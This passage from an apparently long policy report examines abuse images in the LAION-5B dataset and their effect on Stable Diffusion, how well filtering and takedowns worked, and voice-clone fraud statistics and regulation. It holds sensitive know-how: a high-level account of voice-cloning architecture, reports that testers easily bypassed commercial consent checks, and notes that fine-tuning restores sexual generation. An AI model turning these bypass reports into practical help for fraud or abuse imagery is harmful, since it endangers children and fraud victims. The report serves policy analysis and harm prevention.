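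LAION (2024) rejects estimates of that size. It compared the index with more than 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, along with hashes from Thiel, and found 2,236 matching links, including his 1,008. LAION calls this a strict upper bound, but it applies only to images those organisations already knew about, and exact hashes miss altered copies. The search therefore doesn't support the higher estimates or rule them out.

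Even at the lower figures, and however small their share of the index, the images matter because each one records the abuse of a real child. Anyone who downloaded the full set of pictures in 2023 almost certainly possessed some of them. Duplicates add a further danger, because an image model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears many times in its training data, and could generate new images that resemble a particular victim.

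### How much the abuse images shaped the model

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was very probably trained on some of this material. Thiel told Hendrix that the first models used a broad cross-section of the index, including entries rated unsafe, and that most of the CSAM he found was among those entries. The evidence is indirect, however, because the developers used only parts of LAION-5B. Fewer than half of the matches LAION later found were in the English-language part. Stability AI, which supplied computing power for the project, says it trained its own models on a filtered subset and that Runway released version 1.5.

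Thiel wrote that the model could already combine the concepts of sexual activity and children, and that the CSAM did not necessarily have a drastic effect beyond this, though it "likely does still exert influence". Measuring that influence would mean training one model with the abuse images and another without them, which nobody could lawfully do. Press coverage was less cautious and tended to treat the images as a cause of the model's abilities. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, wrote that the images had made it easier for AI systems to produce realistic explicit pictures of fake children.

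Thorn explains that a model can acquire the ability to generate child abuse images in two ways. It may learn directly from abuse images, or it may combine what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Checking the data against hash lists addresses only the first, so the second would remain even if LAION had removed every illegal picture.

LAION argues, with some justification, that open datasets are safer because outsiders can inspect them, as Thiel did. Closed developers have since found the same problem in their own data. Amazon says in a 2025 transparency report that it scanned billions of pieces of public content, detected 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM, and removed them before training its models.

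But the audit of LAION-5B came 21 months after the dataset's release, and by then people had copied both the index and the models trained on it. Someone had reported a suspicious entry to the hosting site Hugging Face in August 2022 and waited seven months for a response. Outsiders could find the problem because the dataset was open, but nobody was required to look for it before release. Amazon's scan shows that a company can check its data privately, although outsiders then have to trust its account.

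### What filtering achieved

LAION could have excluded nearly all the known abuse images. Thiel thought a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known example while it assembled the index. LAION instead relied on a general image classifier and a list of keywords, including legal terms that worked poorly with the classifier. One of its engineers acknowledged in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

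Removing adult pornography would have done more to limit what the model could produce. Stability AI soon tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, by training it on LAION data filtered for adult content. Kamachee and colleagues later compared three generations of the model on a large model-sharing site.

| Version | Search hits for sexual content | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per other variant |
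|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | more than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| XL | more than 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Much of the drop for version 2 reflects the model's general unpopularity. Sexual variants were about 200 times rarer than for version 1, but other variants were also about 80 times rarer. The ratios imply that version 2 had only about 930 of these other variants, against roughly 76,000 for version 1. The ratio of sexual to other variants fell by a little more than half, which is a better guide to the filter's specific effect. It may understate that effect if people abandoned version 2 because of the filter, as some said online that they had. These counts cover sexual content in general, so they are only indirect evidence about CSAM.

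People who disliked the filtered version could keep using version 1.5. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) quotes the Stanford report's description of "widespread dissatisfaction from the community" with version 2.0. Stability AI told The Register that it had disagreed with Runway's decision to release 1.5. Kamachee and colleagues suspect that Stability AI resumed training on sexual images for its XL model in 2023, although the company did not state this in the model's technical report.

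The users' choice suggests that restoring the missing ability was more trouble than going back to an older model. It doesn't show what they would have done if every early version had been filtered. Thorn thinks better data practices by the original developers would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who fine-tuned the model followed them too. This judgement is counterfactual, but Thorn bases it on the variants offenders used, most of which already had extra training on pornography.

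A different proposal is to leave pornography in the data and remove images of children. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, describes a test of this by Ana-Maria Cretu and colleagues. They evaluated more than twenty automated methods for finding images of children, which caught about 94% of them. If 1% of a dataset the size of LAION-5B showed children, a filter that good would still leave 3.5 million such pictures. The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and prompted them for a harmless substitute concept, children wearing glasses. Filtering made these images harder to generate, but at most ten extra attempts were enough. As a side effect, the models trained on filtered data produced noticeably older women when prompted for a picture of a mother.

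The experiment is evidence against filtering out children, but it provides little evidence about filtering out pornography, which Stability AI did for version 2.0. A closer case is Wan, an open video model that users fine-tuned to produce sexual videos even though its developer, Alibaba, had reported filtering the training data. Alibaba described the filtering in one sentence and did not answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or fine-tuning undid the effect of a good one. The two explanations would call for different duties on developers.

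Other developers have disclosed even less. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten popular open video models and wrote to all the developers. None reported testing whether fine-tuning could make its model produce sexual content, and none described training the model to resist such fine-tuning. Research on this kind of training is at an early stage, though one method withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images.

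Kamachee and colleagues argue that imperfect barriers still reduce harm, and cite a study of online piracy that found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is persuasive for teenagers who make sexual images of classmates, many of whom have little technical skill. It is less persuasive for the offenders Thorn describes, who are highly motivated and often technically skilled. A filter might therefore prevent many images of schoolchildren but do little to hinder the communities where offenders trade CSAM.

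### Withdrawing the dataset and the model

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone could have found those links by comparing the cleaned version with the old one. LAION therefore also deleted about 65 million other entries, to hide the illegal links among them, and released the cleaned version in August 2024.

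Cleaning the index had no effect on models developers had already trained. Thiel praised LAION's work but called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face 22 months after releasing it and the day before the new index appeared. The company described this as a planned retirement of old research models. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an essay by two campaigners who had been pressing the companies about the model, reports more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the preceding month. Another large site continued to host the model and hundreds of its derivatives. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre had already told O'Brien and Hadero that the model could not be taken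 back.

### What the recent surges count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and assesses child abuse images online, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is 2.8 times as many per month. The number of AI-generated videos it found grew even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

These figures count what analysts found and confirmed, which depends partly on where they looked. In 2023 the IWF examined some 11,000 AI images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. That is about two-thirds of its total for the whole of 2025, so the annual figures cover only a small part of the existing material. The figures also don't show which models made the images, so the rise is good evidence of a worsening problem but adds nothing to Thorn's older evidence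 about open models.

In the United States, NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and concerned possible CSAM in training data. According to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, Amazon said that none of the 380,000 reports it filed in the first half of 2025 involved AI-generated material. Those reports made up nearly 80% of all "generative AI" reports in that period.

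The confusion comes from NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single checkbox for generative AI. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that a company may tick it for a newly generated image, a text request or an old photograph in a training set. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, still six times the figure for 2024. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, those 400,000 include more than 12,000 reports of CSAM that other companies found in training data and just over 7,000 about users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. Any total for 2026 will have the same problem unless NCMEC separates these categories. If anything, the Amazon reports are a sign of prevention, since they record images that a developer removed before training.

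### Banning purpose-built models or regulating design

In February 2025, the UK government proposed an offence in its Crime and Policing Bill of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence applies whatever the model's size, and it lets police act against someone who has a model fine-tuned on abuse images even if they find no such images. This supports the frontier position, because it shows that criminal law can reach small harmful models without changing the rules for AI developers. But the offence depends on what a model was made or adapted to do, so it would not have applied to Runway's release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose model that offenders misused.

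The IWF wants the law to go further and require developers to design their models safely. This would apply the deployed-model position to image generators, since the duty would depend on what a model can produce and would apply before release, however little computing the training took. Voluntary promises have left gaps. Neither Runway nor Alibaba was among the ten companies that initially signed the child-safety principles Thorn helped to launch in 2024. A duty to check training data against hash lists looks practical, since Amazon scanned billions of items for possible CSAM before training its models. Requiring developers to keep pornography out of the training data would do more to limit what a model can produce, but regulators would need to test models after fine-tuning to find out whether those limits had lasted.

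## Voice-clone fraud and the missing link to open models

Researchers have traced many sexual deepfakes and abuse images to open-weight models, at least in the places they studied. There is much less evidence linking voice-clone fraud to these models. Official figures record how much money people lost but not which software produced the voices. In the best-known case where analysts identified the software, it was a closed commercial service.

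### How a model copies a voice

A cloning model learns from recordings of thousands of people how human voices vary, so it needs only a short sample to imitate a new one. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, describe an influential early system, SV2TTS, that could do this from a few seconds of audio. It has three parts. An encoder, which first learned to judge whether two clips come from the same speaker, turns the sample into a short list of numbers describing the voice. A synthesiser combines those numbers with the new text and predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each frequency from moment to moment. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into sound:

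$$\text{speech} = V\big(S(t, E(x))\big)$$

where $x$ is the sample, $t$ the text, and $E$, $S$ and $V$ the encoder, synthesiser and vocoder. Nobody has to retrain anything for a new victim, because a different sample simply gives different numbers. Some later systems, such as VALL-E, convert audio into a sequence of codes and continue the sequence as a chatbot continues a sentence, so the new words come out in the voice of the sample.

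Both open and commercial tools can do this. Sharma and colleagues mention Coqui TTS among the open-source libraries people run on their own machines, and ElevenLabs and Resemble AI among the popular commercial services. Resemble AI also publishes Chatterbox, an open-weight model with about half a billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a home computer. Puri's simulations had already suggested that models of modest size could produce all the audio a fraud campaign needs.

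### What the FBI counted

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, the center labelled complaints related to AI. These 22,364 complaints accounted for 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of the losses.

| AI-related complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Share of AI-related losses |
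|---|---|---|
| All types | $893 million | 100% |
| Investment fraud | $632 million | 71% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | 3.4% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | 2.1% |
| Family-distress calls | just over $5 million | 0.6% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to make a company transfer money. In a family-distress call, the caller pretends to be a relative who urgently needs money. The FBI treats distress calls as a kind of confidence fraud. It doesn't make clear whether the $5 million includes calls in which nobody suspected AI, but if it does, cloned voices account for even less of the money lost.

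The $893 million covers every complaint that refers to AI, so it does not measure voice cloning. The reference could be to a chatbot's messages, a fake profile or a deepfake video. Some of the frauds may not have involved AI. Winters (2026) notes in *The AI Deception Machine*, written testimony to the US Senate's committee on ageing, that investment scammers often promise that AI will trade cryptocurrency on the victim's behalf. A victim would naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if the trading system did not exist. The FBI does not report how many of its 4,356 AI-related investment complaints are of this kind.

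Voice cloning is also used in frauds other than distress calls. The FBI describes investment frauds that use the cloned voices of celebrities and executives, so some unknown part of the $632 million belongs in the count. Sharma and colleagues cite a single incident in which criminals used synthetic executive voices to authorise company transfers of more than $35 million, which exceeds all the losses from AI-related business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025.

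Victims' reports probably miss many cases, because a person fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. The FBI says investment fraud cost more than $8 billion in total, and takes the gap between that and the AI-related figure as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. This is plausible, but the gap doesn't measure how many of the other frauds used AI.

Many victims also never report a fraud to anyone in authority. The July 2026 update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to correct for this and puts the true cost of AI-enabled crime at $6.3 billion. The calculation rests on a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. Dividing 1 by 0.14 gives a multiplier of about 7.1, and

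$$\$893 \text{ million} \times 7.1 \approx \$6.3 \text{ billion}$$

The Consumer Federation calls this estimate conservative, since some studies have found reporting rates of only 4–5%. But the method assumes that victims who didn't report lost as much on average as those who did. The AI-related complaints average about $40,000 each, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to report it than people who lose $200. The survey also predates cheap voice cloning and covers fraud in general. Multiplying the FBI's total by 7.1 doesn't separate voice cloning from chatbots, or scams that used AI from scams that promised nonexistent trading robots. The same multiplier would raise the losses from distress calls to only about $36 million.

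### Which tools made the voices

Neither the FBI nor the Consumer Federation breaks these losses down by whether the voice model was open or commercial. No study has traced voice-clone fraud to particular model families, as the message-board study did for sexual deepfakes. Such tracing is difficult partly because phone calls usually leave no recording, whereas deepfake images stay online for researchers to examine.

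In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's primary election, a robocall imitating President Biden urged voters in the state not to vote. Pindrop, a security company, analysed the audio and concluded that it had very probably come from ElevenLabs. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs then suspended the account responsible. The call was political deception rather than financial fraud, but it shows that someone who wanted a convincing clone of a famous voice did not need to download a model.

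One case is weak evidence of how often fraudsters use commercial services rather than open models, and solved cases may not be typical. A commercial service has account records and can often recognise its own audio. Someone who runs an open model at home leaves no such records, so even a thorough search of solved cases would tend to overstate the role of commercial services.

Tests of those services show how easily fraudsters could use them. For *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025), Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio using Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), four of the six asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone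 the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers easily got round this. Descript did best by requiring a spoken consent statement, though that was not foolproof either. According to NBC News' *AI can steal your voice, and there's not much you can do*, a custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four.

More than a year later, at least one of the services still had much the same weakness. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which asks federal and state authorities to act against Speechify, alleges that the company clones voices from as little as five seconds of audio. Speechify had added a script for the speaker to read but, according to the complaint, did not check whether the recording matched it. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the New Hampshire message. They also generated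 a grandchild's plea for bail money. The complaint is an advocacy group's case against a company, and its tests show what the product allowed but don't show whether fraudsters have used it that way.

Better checks are technically possible. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a demonstration in which the speaker must read out a newly generated sentence that gives consent and names the model, Chatterbox. If the words match, the system makes the clone from that recording, so an old clip of somebody else won't work. A company could build this check into a hosted service, but someone who had downloaded Chatterbox could run it without the check.

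### How the two sides use voice fraud

Voice cloning is a good example for supporters of the deployed-model position. The tools are cheap and need far less computing than frontier models, and several companies sold them with hardly any safeguards. Winters, of the Consumer Federation, blames mainstream products in particular and says the problem is not just "people using open-source AI the wrong way". His argument supports requiring consent checks from any company that sells cloning, whatever the size of its model, but gives much less support to duties on developers who release weights.

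Winters goes too far in attributing the growth of fraud to AI. He writes that losses have "absolutely exploded" since generative AI reached the market. But by his own figures, losses reported to the FBI rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $6.9 billion in 2021, before cheap voice clones or ChatGPT. They reached $12.5 billion in 2023 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Each two-year increase was larger in dollars than the one before, but the growth rate fell from 97% to 81% to 67%. AI may still have kept losses higher than they would otherwise have been.

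Defenders of open weights can reply that the marginal risk is small, because a fraudster who can get a clone for a dollar gains little by downloading a model. This is reasonable while commercial services remain so lax, but if they all adopted a working consent check, fraudsters would have a reason to switch to open models and the marginal risk would rise. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledged to Claburn, a reporter for The Register, that open-source voice software complicates matters. The lack of frauds attributed to open models doesn't show that they are harmless, since nobody has counted how many frauds used them.

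Supporters of the frontier position argue that other laws already cover voice fraud and that a compute threshold would be a strange way to fight it. They are right about thresholds, but the other laws have had mixed results so far.

### Rules for calls, impersonation and payments

In February 2024, weeks after the Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under an existing robocall law, which generally requires callers to get the recipient's consent. The commission later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million, and the phone company that carried it agreed to pay $1 million and check its callers more strictly. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges.

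The case shows that regulators can punish a mass caller they can identify, along with the company that connected the calls. A fraudster abroad who calls one victim at a time is harder to find, and was already breaking the law before the ruling. *AI Voice Cloning Scams* (Leo, 2026), a blog post for a scam-checking company, says that enforcement has not kept up with the technology. The FBI's figures can't show whether the ruling reduced cloned-voice calls, because the bureau only began labelling AI-related complaints the following year.

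Rules on impersonation have moved more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bans posing as a business or government agency, but in March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) was still asking it to finish a rule against impersonating individuals, which would cover a scammer posing as someone's grandchild. Consumer Reports also wanted companies held responsible if they knowingly facilitate fraud. The FTC has since become more lenient toward toolmakers. Winters' testimony cites its December 2025 decision to set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, and to limit the liability of companies that supply the means of deception. Consumer Reports argues that services with minimal safeguards may already be violating consumer protection law, but this argument is of little use if the regulator does not want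 to bring a case.

The remedy with the best evidence behind it is freezing the money at the bank. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze it. In 2025 the FBI did this in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and $679 million, or 58%, was frozen. The method works equally well whether the voice on the phone came from an open model, a commercial service or a human mimic. But the frozen money equals only about 3% of all losses reported that year, and the FBI presumably made these requests where it had the best chance of acting in time.

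Bank freezes also often can't recover the largest AI-related losses. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency made up $659 million of the $893 million, and once a victim has sent cryptocurrency to a scammer, there is often no bank holding the money. The FBI therefore tries to reach victims while they are still paying. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom had not known they were being defrauded, and it estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. Congress is considering the SCAM Act, which would make online platforms verify their advertisers. This could stop ads with fake celebrity endorsements before anyone sees them, but it would not stop phone calls that use a clone of a relative's voice.
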